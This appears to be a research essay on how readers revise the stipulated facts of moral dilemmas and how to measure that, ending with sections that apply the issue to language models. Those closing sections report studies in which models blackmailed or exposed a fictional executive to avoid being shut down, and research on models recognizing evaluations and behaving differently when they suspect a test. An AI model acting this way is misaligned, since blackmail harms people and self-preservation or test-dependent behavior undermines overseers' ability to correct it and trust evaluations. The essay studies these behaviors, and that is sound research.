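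In a third study, 53 students gave their verdict and answered questions about their beliefs four weeks later. Only 14 of them both accepted that the siblings came to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Four of these 14 had disapproved of the siblings, and after an interview only one still disapproved and was unable or unwilling to resolve the contradiction. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53. Dividing by 53 makes dumbfounding look rarer than the data can show, because 39 of the students had a reason for disapproval available and could not have counted as dumbfounded, whatever had actually produced their verdicts. Among the other 14, the rate was 1 in 14, which is statistically compatible with anything from nearly zero to about a third.

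Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that people can accept that a story ends well and still have a reason to disapprove. We condemn a drunk driver for the risk he took even if he gets home safely. Julie and Mark couldn't have known beforehand that all would go well either. In a version of the story that made them first cousins, 238 people rated how likely it was that there could have been harmful consequences, and then how wrong the act was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64. For a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a discarded corpse, the correlation was 0.42. Two further samples, of 205 and 200 people, gave correlations between 0.54 and 0.63 for six stories.

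Under these two explanations, the same "not OK" means different things. According to Royzman and colleagues, the reader's scenario belief contradicts the stipulation, so the verdict is about a story in which the siblings get hurt. According to Stanley and colleagues, the reader believes the stipulation but gives weight to the risk at the time of the act, which the stipulation leaves open. Asking "Do you believe that nobody came to harm?" would identify the first kind of reader but not the second. If either explanation is right, a person who runs out of things to say in an interview may still have a reason for the verdict.

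Studies have not clearly shown that either explanation predicts disapproval better than disgust does. In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, disapproval had a correlation of 0.60 with doubt that the relationship would survive, compared with 0.30 for disgust. Stanley and colleagues found that disgust was the stronger predictor in five of their six stories, with correlations between disgust and wrongness as high as 0.80. The results may differ because the two groups measured disgust differently. Royzman's group asked about physical signs such as nausea and gagging, whereas Stanley's group asked people how disgusted they felt, and people also use "disgusted" to express moral disapproval.

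Readers can also replace a stipulation about how the world works. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be free and responsible if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. To learn what most people think, researchers describe a deterministic world and ask whether someone in it is responsible for what they do. Many respondents say yes, and some philosophers conclude that ordinary people see no conflict between responsibility and determinism. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) reexamined two classic studies of this kind and found that readers had brought indeterminism into the deterministic story. If a respondent blames a thief because she thinks he could still have decided otherwise, with the same past and the same laws, she is judging a different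 world from the one described, so her answer is not evidence that she thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism.

### Does the belief come from the verdict?

Beliefs and verdicts might correlate because people's verdicts shape their beliefs. Someone who finds incest repugnant may conclude that it must end badly, and someone who can't bear the thought of pushing a man may decide that pushing him wouldn't work. Kurt Gray and colleagues provided independent evidence for this in 2014, when they found that people quickly and automatically infer harm from acts they consider wrong, even when the acts seem to have no victim.

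Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have reasoned this way, but they argue that it wouldn't matter, because a person who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. This is a good reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't answer Haidt's broader claim that the feeling comes before the reasons.

The direction of influence between a respondent's beliefs and her aversions matters for measuring her values. If she reports a low chance of success only because she dislikes pushing someone, a researcher who relies on her report will attribute part of her aversion to a belief she doesn't hold, and so underestimate how much weight she gives to not using a person as a means.

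Changing the order of the questions is one way to look for such rationalization. In their second experiment, Shou and Song asked some people for probabilities before the verdict and others after it. A third group had an extra option that saved everyone, such as braking while turning the truck away from the bystander. About nine in ten took it, so they had no choice between killing and letting die to defend when they estimated the probabilities for those two options. The estimates hardly differed among the three groups. Shou and colleagues later repeated the test with a third option in four of their dilemmas, including the footbridge, and again found no significant difference. Royzman and colleagues, who measured verdicts and beliefs four weeks apart, found no link between either measure and questionnaire scores for the desire to be consistent.

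It therefore seems unlikely that people invent probabilities mainly to defend an answer they have already given. But a reader may recoil from the killing as soon as she reads about it, and this could affect her estimates whatever the order of the questions. Offering a third option does not prevent this reaction, since she can still find pushing the man horrible when she has a better choice.

A better test is to change the belief and see whether the verdict changes too. Shou and colleagues gave 272 people eight dilemmas in which the outcomes either "will" happen or have a "100% chance" of happening. Support for killing was higher with the numerical wording in all seven dilemmas with reported figures, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. On the footbridge it rose from 36 to 43 percent. In their statistical model, which allows for differences between respondents, the odds of choosing to kill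 were 4.3 times as high with the numerical wording, but the odds ratios for the individual dilemmas were only 1.3 to 2.3. They recommend that researchers state probabilities as numbers. However, they did not ask these respondents what they believed, and percentages may also encourage people to treat the choice as a calculation.

Stanley and colleagues tried something similar with 636 people. Some read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three harmless ways the story could have differed, such as the cousins visiting Switzerland. The reminders of possible harm raised the average wrongness rating on a seven-point scale from 4.57 to 5.04 for Julie and Mark, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer. These effects are small (0.23 and 0.29 standard deviations), but they show that thinking about possible harm can make a verdict harsher.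 The researchers didn't measure how likely participants thought the harm was, so the study doesn't show whether the reminders worked by making it seem more likely or only more vivid.

The most direct manipulation is to state different probabilities. Shou and colleagues describe earlier work in which lowering the stated probabilities from 100 percent to 80, 50 and 20 eventually led about 80 percent of participants to change their decision. This is good evidence that beliefs about outcomes can change verdicts. But when the one person's death remained certain, most people who had chosen to kill switched as soon as the five deaths became less than certain. They preferred a 50 percent chance of five deaths, or 2.5 deaths on average, to one certain death. A researcher who multiplies lives by probabilities would mistake this dislike of a certain loss for an additional objection to killing.

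Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, varied the plausibility of dilemmas while keeping the actions and their stated consequences the same. In two experiments with 417 participants, the implausible versions led to more judgments that followed moral rules, such as the rule against killing, instead of favoring the best outcome. Doubts that the rescue would work could explain this, but the researchers also mention reactance, the tendency to resist pressure. A respondent may notice that an absurd story is pushing her toward killing someone and refuse to go along, regardless of who she thinks would survive.

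A dilemma can also be realistic as a whole but have an implausible rescue. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, distinguished these two kinds of realism during the pandemic. In their first experiment, 140 people in France imagined running a hospital department where taking treatment from one patient would save five others. Half read about oxygen for coronavirus patients, and half about antibiotics for people poisoned by contaminated water. Participants rated the coronavirus version as more realistic (5.3 against 4.4 on a six-point scale of how likely such an event was in real life), but the two groups' moral answers did not differ significantly. Both versions were medical emergencies, and both groups were living through a pandemic, so realism might matter more between less similar cases.

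A second experiment, with 320 students, also varied the plausibility of the sacrifice. In the plausible versions, taking the treatment was certain to save the five and nothing else could. In the implausible versions, the rescue was uncertain and people could imagine better alternatives. This time the researchers checked that beliefs had changed, and the average rating of how likely the act was to save the five rose from 3.56 to 4.87 on the six-point scale. Students who read the plausible versions were more willing to take the treatment away, but they did not consider it significantly more appropriate. The effect was small, explaining about 2 percent of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained. Because the plausible versions differed in two ways, it is unclear how much of the effect came from belief in the rescue and how much from the lack of alternatives.

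Carron, Blanc and Brigaud returned to the question with Royce Anders in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024). They gave 334 students three dilemmas, including the footbridge, either with the usual story or as bare questions. The bare footbridge question still mentioned using a stranger's body to stop the trolley and save five workmen, but left out the assurances that this was the only way and that it would succeed. The full stories raised willingness to act by 0.50 points on a six-point scale and again left judgments of appropriateness unchanged. The students also found the sacrifice slightly more plausible when they had read the story (3.31 against 3.03). In a statistical analysis, this difference in plausibility accounted for about a sixth of the rise in willingness (0.08 points). That share is uncertain because the students rated plausibility after giving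 their moral answers, so some may have adjusted the belief to fit the choice.

Both French studies found that plausibility affected what people said they would do but not what they considered appropriate, whereas Körner and colleagues found a change in moral judgments. The French results may arise because people answer "Is it appropriate?" mainly by consulting a rule and "Would you do it?" by imagining the results. If so, doubts about the stated facts will distort answers to the second question more, and a researcher who asks only the first may wrongly conclude that everyone believed the story.

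## Techniques for holding scenario beliefs fixed

Readers revise the facts of a story, so a researcher comparing two versions of a dilemma has to make sure that only the intended fact differs in readers' minds. Research on moral luck shows how easily this fails. Moral luck is the puzzle of whether people deserve different judgments for results they didn't control. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses two stories in which a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. Both mothers do the same thing with the same information, so a reader who judges Anna more harshly seems to give weight to bad luck.

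In one group, 196 people each read one of the stories. They judged Anna's act more wrong than Beth's by 0.44 standard deviations, and thought she deserved more punishment by 0.79. Another 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers. The differences shrank to 0.16 for wrongness and 0.47 for punishment. In this second group, 89 percent rated the two acts equally wrong, but only 64 percent gave them the same rating for punishment.

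A further experiment, in which 566 people again read one story each, suggests why. On average, Anna's readers put the chance of an accident at 59 percent and Beth's readers at 47 percent. Anna's readers also agreed more strongly that she should have expected an accident, but they didn't think she actually knew more. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The ending changed readers' scenario beliefs about the risk, and what looked like a judgment about luck was partly a judgment about carelessness.

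Reading the stories side by side makes it obvious that the risk was the same. But it also shows readers what the researcher varied, and sometimes it changes the question. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment about firing a rocket to save two people from a missile. Some participants rated a rocket that was certain to kill one bystander, and others rated one with a 25 percent chance of killing four. On average, the two groups were almost equally confident that someone should fire the rocket. But participants who had to choose between the two rockets preferred the one that spread the risk. Nelkin and colleagues don't consider these results inconsistent, because the ratings compared firing a rocket with doing nothing, while the choice compared the two rockets with each other. That explanation doesn't apply to Anna and Beth. "How wrong was it?"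 means the same thing whether or not the reader knows about the other mother, so a difference that mostly disappears when people read both stories is probably a mistake.

### Three ways to reduce hindsight bias

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for methods that don't require people to judge two cases, because a juror sees only the case in which something went wrong. Their ten experiments had 2,043 participants. In the main story, a farmer named Ms. Russel houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden flood kills a worker and his two children. The bad ending raised readers' estimates of how likely a flood had been, and they judged her more negligent and more blameworthy.

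The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Probability anchoring**: readers estimate the chance of a flood before they learn the ending, and again afterward.
- **Counterfactual priming**: readers see both possible endings and learn which one happened.
- **Probability stabilizing**: an expert witness states that there was a 5 percent chance of a flood that year.

The table gives the effect of the bad ending in standard deviations. Probability here means how likely the flood was "from an objective point of view".

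| Method | Probability | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Anchoring | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Priming | not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Stabilizing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczeń pooled these results with those for a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection, and found that anchoring did not significantly reduce the effect on either objective probability or blame. Readers apparently revise even an estimate they have just written down once they know the ending. Priming and stabilizing significantly reduced the effect on probability, negligence, blame and punishment.

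Even so, more than half of the readers who heard the expert put the risk above 5 percent. Stabilizing made beliefs similar in the two versions but did not make them match the stipulated 5 percent. This is good enough for comparing the versions, but not for calculating a value from that figure.

With beliefs about the risk nearly equal, the remaining effect on blame looks more like a real value weight on results. Beliefs could still explain part of it, because readers of the bad ending also tended to think Ms. Russel had less reason to expect a dry year (0.25 standard deviations, just short of significance). Adding the expert also meant that both versions mentioned a court case, which is odd if there was no flood. Readers of the neutral ending may have inferred that she had done something seriously wrong, which would narrow the difference in blame for a reason unrelated to the 5 percent.

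### Stating and varying the probabilities

A more common approach is to write the probabilities into the dilemma. *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a man named Harry who can certainly save two people, but only by raising the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. In different versions, the risk rose from 0 to 25 percent, from 25 to 50, from 50 to 75 or from 75 to 100. In every version, acting saves two people and adds one expected death (0.25 × 4). Participants' average confidence that Harry should act, on a scale from −5 to 5, fell from 1.55 to 1.19, 0.89 and −0.55 as the starting risk rose, although they would have judged all four versions alike if they had multiplied lives by probabilities.

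Inattention doesn't explain this. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 329 people to recall the bystanders' risk before and after Harry's plan, and 71 percent got both numbers right. Among those who did, average confidence was 1.19 when the risk ended at 50 percent and −1.77 when it ended at 100. The size of the increase, 25 or 50 points, made no significant difference. People can remember a number without believing it, but a general doubt about the figures probably wouldn't produce such strong opposition to the plans that end in certain death.

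Comparing plans side by side corrects hindsight bias, but it doesn't generally bring answers closer to expected value. In this case it moved them further away. People who judged one plan at a time favored raising the risk from 95 to 100 percent (0.75) and opposed raising it from 0 to 95 percent (−1.85). This is sensible, since the first plan loses 0.2 lives on average and the second loses 3.8. People who had to choose between the two plans showed no significant preference.

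A later set of experiments shows where multiplication works better. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, define the expected ratio of a plan as

expected ratio = (number saved × chance of saving them) / (number killed × chance of killing them)

When only the killing was uncertain, people's confidence followed this ratio closely. They found a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people to save five about as acceptable as killing one person for certain. But when the rescue was uncertain, they departed from the ratio. Nelkin and colleagues report that people generally favored sacrificing four to save five for certain, but opposed sacrificing four for a 1 percent chance of saving 500.

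The *p* in the footbridge formula is the chance of a rescue, and people don't simply multiply by such probabilities. If a researcher states a 50 percent chance that the push will work, a dislike of uncertain rescues will look like a larger *k*, the weight against using a person as a means. Stating that the push is certain to work avoids this, but people tend not to believe it. One compromise is to state the same probability in every version and vary something else, so that most of the distortion cancels out.

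### When one detail changes the rest of the story

Changing one stated fact can also change what readers believe about facts the story never mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a condition for avoiding this. Let *Z* be the version that a respondent reads and *B* the respondent's beliefs about the background of the story. The versions are information equivalent if, for every respondent,

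B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Assigning versions of a scenario at random makes the groups of readers similar before they read, but it doesn't guarantee that they will hold the same beliefs about the scenario, because each group draws its own conclusions from the version it reads.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition with an earlier experiment by Tomz and Weeks on whether citizens are reluctant to attack a democracy. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months, and asked whether they would support a military attack on it. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not. If the first group is less willing to attack, it may be because they value peace between democracies. But readers who know that democracies tend to be richer and are more often allies of the United States will also picture a different country.

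The researchers used placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. A good placebo question concerns something that the changed detail might suggest and that matters to the verdict, but that the detail could not have caused. The researchers asked about the country's region, wealth, religion, ethnic makeup, oil reserves, trade, alliances and a few other features as they were ten years earlier, so that readers would not treat the answers as results of democracy. In the basic version of the story, all of these beliefs differed significantly between the two groups. Readers of the democratic version were more likely to imagine a wealthy, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States.

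The researchers then compared three remedies. Telling readers that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, made no noticeable difference. Specifying the country's military strength, trade and alliances made beliefs about trade and alliances more similar but left large differences in beliefs about region, wealth and religion.

The most effective remedy was to let chance decide the important detail within the story, which Dafoe and colleagues call an embedded natural experiment. In this version, the country was a fragile democracy until an officer shot at its president. The bullet either hit him in the head and the army took power, or hit him in the shoulder and democracy survived. Where a bullet lands has almost nothing to do with a country's religion or trade, so readers had little reason to imagine two different countries. Their beliefs about the democracy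 and the non-democracy were more similar than in the other version, even on the details that version had specified. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, so in this case the main result didn't depend on the remedy.

Each remedy can introduce problems of its own. Specifying many details can produce a country that readers find impossible, and even one added detail can widen the differences in background beliefs. If the story takes place in the Middle East, for instance, the word "democracy" changes beliefs about religion more than it would elsewhere. An embedded natural experiment applies only to places where the accident could happen, and it may bring in feelings about the accident. Readers might spare the democracy out of sympathy for its wounded president. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a story in which killing a dictator led to democracy, and found a similar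 result. Readers can also draw inferences from a chance outcome. In an experiment on whether free childcare makes people more willing to accept a promotion, a lottery for childcare places reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not remove them. The researchers suggest that readers who won may have assumed that the firm offered many places.

Adding people to the trolley track can help detect a trained "no", but it is open to the same objection. Thirty people on a track suggest a busy place where someone might notice the trolley and raise the alarm, so the reader's *p* may change along with *N*. A better story would put five workers on one track and thirty on another in both versions, and have a faulty switch send the trolley toward one group at random. Questions about the trolley's speed or brakes could serve as placebo tests.

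### Dropping people who reject the scenario

If the story can't be made believable to everyone, researchers may be tempted to analyze only the people who believed it. Readers can pass a comprehension check, which tests whether they know what the story said, and still fail an acceptance check, which tests what they think is true in it. For example, some people remember that pushing the man will stop the trolley but still doubt it.

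Excluding people who fail an acceptance check can create a false difference between cases. Suppose half of the readers are trusting and believe any story, while the other half are skeptics who believe the lever case but not the footbridge case. Suppose also that 60 percent of the trusting readers and 20 percent of the skeptics approve of killing one to save five, whichever case they read. Approval is then 40 percent in both cases. Excluding those who fail the check removes the skeptics from the footbridge group but nobody from the lever group, so approval rises to 60 percent for the push and stays at 40 percent for the lever. The researcher would wrongly conclude that people think pushing is more acceptable.

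Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) point out in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that equal failure rates don't solve the problem, because different kinds of people may fail in each version. They repeated an experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino on a proposed strike against an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory. The story gave nuclear weapons a 90 percent chance of success and conventional weapons a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance. Readers then said whether nuclear weapons were equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. The original study excluded those who gave the "wrong" answer and found that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as conventional weapons became less effective.

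Among all 2,733 people in the replication, support was practically the same at 70 percent as at 45 percent. Some of those who failed the check had evidently considered the drop from 90 to 70 percent large, while the researchers had called it moderate. Excluding them removed people who answered as they did partly because they disagreed with the researchers.

Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in the analysis, or using only checks given before people read their version. Otherwise, researchers can calculate a range for approval among the people who would pass the check in both versions. Suppose that 10 of every 100 readers fail the check in each version, and that 45 of the 90 who pass in one version approve of pushing. Up to 10 of these 90 would have failed in the other version. If all 10 approve, approval among the rest is 35 out of 80, or 44 percent. If none of them do, it is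 45 out of 80, or 56 percent. When half of the readers fail in each version, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent.

Environmental economists have long had a similar problem. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a program, such as restoring a wetland, and ask how much extra tax people would pay for it. Some people answer zero because the wetland is worth nothing to them. Others answer zero in protest, for example because they think the polluter should pay or that nobody should put a price on nature. Still others reject the scenario because they don't believe that the program would work or that the government would spend the money on it. A zero, much like "do not push", can therefore come from a value weight, an objection to the question or a scenario belief. Economists usually distinguish these cases by asking people why they gave their answer.

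How researchers handle the answers can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people would pay $50 each and the other 400 answer zero, 150 because they place no value on the wetland, 150 in protest at the tax and 100 because they reject the scenario. Counting every zero gives an average of $30, but this treats an objection to the tax as indifference to the wetland. Excluding the protesters and those who reject the scenario raises the average to $40, but this assumes that they value the wetland as much as everyone else does, on average. Researchers also need to ask follow-up questions of people who agree to pay, since some of them may be imagining a program that restores every wetland in the region.

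### Adjusting for what people believe

Researchers can also keep every participant, ask how likely they think the rescue is, and adjust for their answers statistically, as Shou and Song did. In effect, this compares readers of different versions who gave the same estimate. The version people read influenced their estimates, so this method has the same flaw as exclusion, even though it seems to hold belief fixed.

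Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the problem with an imaginary civics class that raises both interest in politics and turnout at elections. Suppose that researchers compare only students with low interest after the class. Those who took the class and still have little interest are the hardest to reach, and many come from poor families. Those who didn't take it include many students whom the class would have interested. The first group may vote less, which makes the class look harmful. In simplified form,

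adjusted difference = true effect + γ × (difference in *u* between the compared groups)

where *u* is a trait that nobody measured, such as family income, and γ is its effect on the outcome. Random assignment makes the average of *u* equal in the full groups, but not among people selected for having the same level of interest. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

In the trolley cases, a 70 percent estimate of success is ordinary for someone reading about the lever but fairly optimistic for someone reading about the push. If optimists are also more willing to act, the footbridge readers who give that estimate are unusually willing to push, and the adjusted result understates people's objection to pushing. The difference that remained after Shou and colleagues adjusted for beliefs is therefore not a clean measure of a value weight. A difference that disappears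 after adjustment also does not prove that beliefs explained it.

Even specialists often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had adjusted for something the experiment could have changed, or excluded people because of it. Adjusting for a trait measured before people read their version doesn't cause this bias.

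An alternative is to divide the version's effect on the verdict by its effect on the belief, as Dafoe and colleagues do using a method called instrumental variables. The method assumes that the version affects the verdict only through that belief, and the result can cast doubt on this assumption. In Kneer and Machery's experiment, the bad ending raised the perceived chance of an accident by 11.4 percentage points and the wrongness rating by 0.83 points. At that rate, going from no risk to certainty would raise the rating by 7.3 points, but a scale from 1 to 7 allows a rise of at most 6. Unless people are especially sensitive to risks near 50 percent, the ending must also have affected their judgment in some other way. Kneer and Machery's own analysis also found that perceived risk and negligence accounted for only part of the effect.

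### What carries over to models

Each new conversation with a model starts without any record of earlier ones, so a researcher can test the same model on both versions of a story without the model comparing them. The researcher can also put both versions in one conversation to see whether the comparison changes the answers. Of the three remedies for hindsight bias, only anchoring requires a single conversation, because the model's earlier estimate has to be in the context.

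Models also make it practical to vary many details at once. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes tests that gave models every possible combination of a story's details, where people may have rated only a sample. Testing every combination doesn't make the impossible ones any more believable, however. A researcher can also ask dozens of placebo questions, each in a new conversation, without tiring the respondent.

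However, if the model gives its verdict in one fresh context and its probability in another, the researcher cannot match each verdict to a belief and can only compare averages. Asking for both in the same conversation restores the match, but one answer can then influence the other. Researchers may also be tempted to keep only the conversations in which the model accepted the story. Because the model may write different reasoning each time, this selects certain lines of reasoning, just as an acceptance check selects certain people.

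Repeated samples are also not independent respondents. A thousand answers from one model give a precise estimate of how that model answers that prompt on that day. In Himmelreich's 1,000 answers to the lever question, the share of "yes" answers had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, yet it was 16 points lower nine days later. Similarly, if the push rate typically varies by 20 points between wordings, an average over five wordings has a standard error of about 9 points (20/√5), however many times the researcher samples each one.

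Giving the model a different personal description each time makes its answers more varied, but doesn't make them equivalent to a survey of people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), such personas brought the spread of answers substantially closer to that of human respondents in two of three tasks, with little change in the third. All the personas share one model, so any mistaken belief the model has about trolleys can appear in every persona's answers.

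## Whether a model accepts the scenario as stated

A model's assumptions about the footbridge case may differ from the researcher's on the stated facts (whether the man's body will stop the trolley), on what the story leaves out (whether someone could shout a warning) and on the occasion (whether this is a real emergency or a test). Each needs a separate check, because a model may accept the stated physics and still treat the case as a likely test.

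### Stated facts that conflict with training

Researchers have mostly studied whether models accept stated facts in problems outside ethics. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave models problems that required several steps of reasoning from a premise that contradicted their training. The models often ignored the premise and relied entirely on their training. For example, a model told to suppose that Paris is in Italy might still say that Parisian schools teach in French. Simple further training often failed to fix this and damaged what the models already knew. Newer models may do better, but a model with this habit would ignore the statement "his body will stop the trolley" and reason from what it had learned about ordinary bodies and trolleys.

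A model can also use a stated fact while treating it as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one test, the model went along with them in 30 percent of its answers, but usually mentioned that they came from the prompt. When a user challenged it twice, it stuck to the false fact in fewer than 1 percent of conversations. The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into the ten words it most strongly suggested at each point. After a false fact, an average of 0.53 of the ten words were similar to "wrong" or "mistaken", compared with 0.007 after a true one.

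This doesn't show that the model would reject a stipulation. In a thought experiment, a person can suppose that the push works without believing that bodies stop trolleys. A respondent accepts the stipulation by choosing on the assumption that the push works.

In *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 set of experiments by Anthropic, models sometimes did not accept the scenario as stated. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair. In one version, Kyle claims in an email that the replacement system has exactly the same priorities as Alex. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86 of 100 samples. Some models rejected Kyle's claim in their reasoning, objecting that it "cannot be verified". This doubt is fairly sensible, since the claim came from a character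 with an interest in the matter and not from the narrator. A model that reasons this way may be acting on a belief that the replacement will do harm, rather than giving weight to its own survival. Anthropic could not determine how much of the behavior came from self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

No study seems to have repeated the human stipulation experiments on models. Researchers could use the 18 dilemmas from Shou and colleagues and vary whether the text says the deaths "will" happen, says they have a "100% chance" of happening, or doesn't mention them. They would ask the model, in fresh contexts, for its choice and for its estimate of the chance of each outcome. Another version would make the rescue more credible, for example by giving the trolley a bumper that cuts the power when it hits anything.

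Because a model can repeat a stated number without using it, the study should also include a question about consequences, such as how many deaths the coroner should expect after the push. With five people on the track, a model that accepts the stipulation should answer one. A model that gives the push a 40 percent chance of working should answer four on average (1 + 0.6 × 5). If the bumper lowers this estimate and raises the push rate, doubt about the rescue probably explains some of the earlier refusals to push.

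### Facts and options the story leaves out

Someone answering a dilemma is also expected to assume that nothing outside the story matters. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put several classic cases to eight models. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Six models immediately chose betrayal. Models also pointed out that trust, reputation or repeated meetings would change the analysis, but they still answered the game as stated. All eight approved of a man named Heinz stealing a drug that could save a life. The paper attributes this agreement partly to the wording, in which he has exhausted the alternatives.

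Models can think of options beyond those a dilemma offers. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 13 models wrote two alternatives for each of 164 dilemmas, one a compromise and the other a reframing of the problem. The models did this on request, so the experiment doesn't show how often an unmentioned alternative influences an answer to "push or don't push".

The blackmail scenario gives some evidence that models look for alternatives unprompted. Anthropic tried to make blackmail the only option by implying that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told Kyle's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told all the employees. A researcher who counts only blackmail would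 group both responses with the harmless refusals.

Unstated options can bias an estimate of a value. Let *q* be the chance that the five people on the track survive without the push, perhaps because they hear a shout. The case for pushing becomes

S = (p − q)N − 1 − k

Suppose a model treats the push as certain to work (*p* = 1), has a *k* of 2 and puts *q* at 25 percent. It switches to pushing at four people, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. A researcher who assumes that *q* is zero will conclude that *k* is 3, mistaking the chance the model gives to another rescue for a stronger objection to using people. To detect this, researchers could state in a random half of the prompts that no other rescue is possible. If the model pushes more often in that half, it was probably allowing for another rescue in the rest.

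### Recognizing a test

One can answer a trolley problem without believing it is real, but researchers who want to predict what a model would do in a real situation need to know whether recognizing a test changes its answer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes prompted awareness, which researchers measure by asking the model whether it is in a test, from unprompted awareness, which the model mentions without being asked. The study also separates clues in the environment, such as an unrealistic mailbox, from clues in the task. Clues in the task, of which a runaway trolley is an extreme example, may be unavoidable because developers probably don't yet give models many of the high-stakes jobs that safety tests describe.

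When asked, models recognize tests fairly well. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues (2025) tried nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Its own study of 12 models and 746 transcripts found scores from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The models may partly be recognizing style. Differences in which model wrote the real transcripts explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

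Unprompted suspicion is often much rarer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, three times each. At least 94 percent of each model's replies showed no sign of suspicion. The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activity. It distinguished test prompts from real ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But models were only slightly more likely to state suspicion on prompts the probe rated as more test-like (the correlation stayed below 0.19).

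A model's written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to what it has detected, and the summaries that outsiders see may leave some of that reasoning out. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness of a test in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning passages and 2.6 percent of the summaries.

Developers' reports describe higher rates in some models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Heidari and colleagues report that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion so often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it had recognized a test, even though its reasoning contained no trace of this.

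### Does the suspicion change the behavior?

Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 samples, the model's responses described the situation as an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time and as a real deployment 21.4 percent of the time, and did not commit to either in the rest. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the samples that described the situation as real, compared with 6.5 percent of those that described it as an evaluation.

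This 49-point difference doesn't measure the effect of suspecting a test, because the model produced both the label and the action in the same run. Reasoning that takes Kyle's emails at face value may lead to both "this is real" and blackmail. If the reasoning begins with ethical doubts, it may end with "this is probably a test" as one more reason to hold back. Comparing the two groups therefore has the same problem as keeping only the conversations in which a model accepted the story. Anthropic also warns that stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the behavior.

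The notice is better evidence, since the researchers decided which samples would include it. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 86 percent of the time when it faced only replacement, and 96 percent when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30 percent, even counting every uncommitted sample as blackmail. Raising the question apparently changed the behavior a great deal. But a reminder that someone may be watching could restrain a model whatever it concludes about the scenario, and such prompts can create the awareness they are used to measure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when researchers took the instructions to reflect out of the system prompt.

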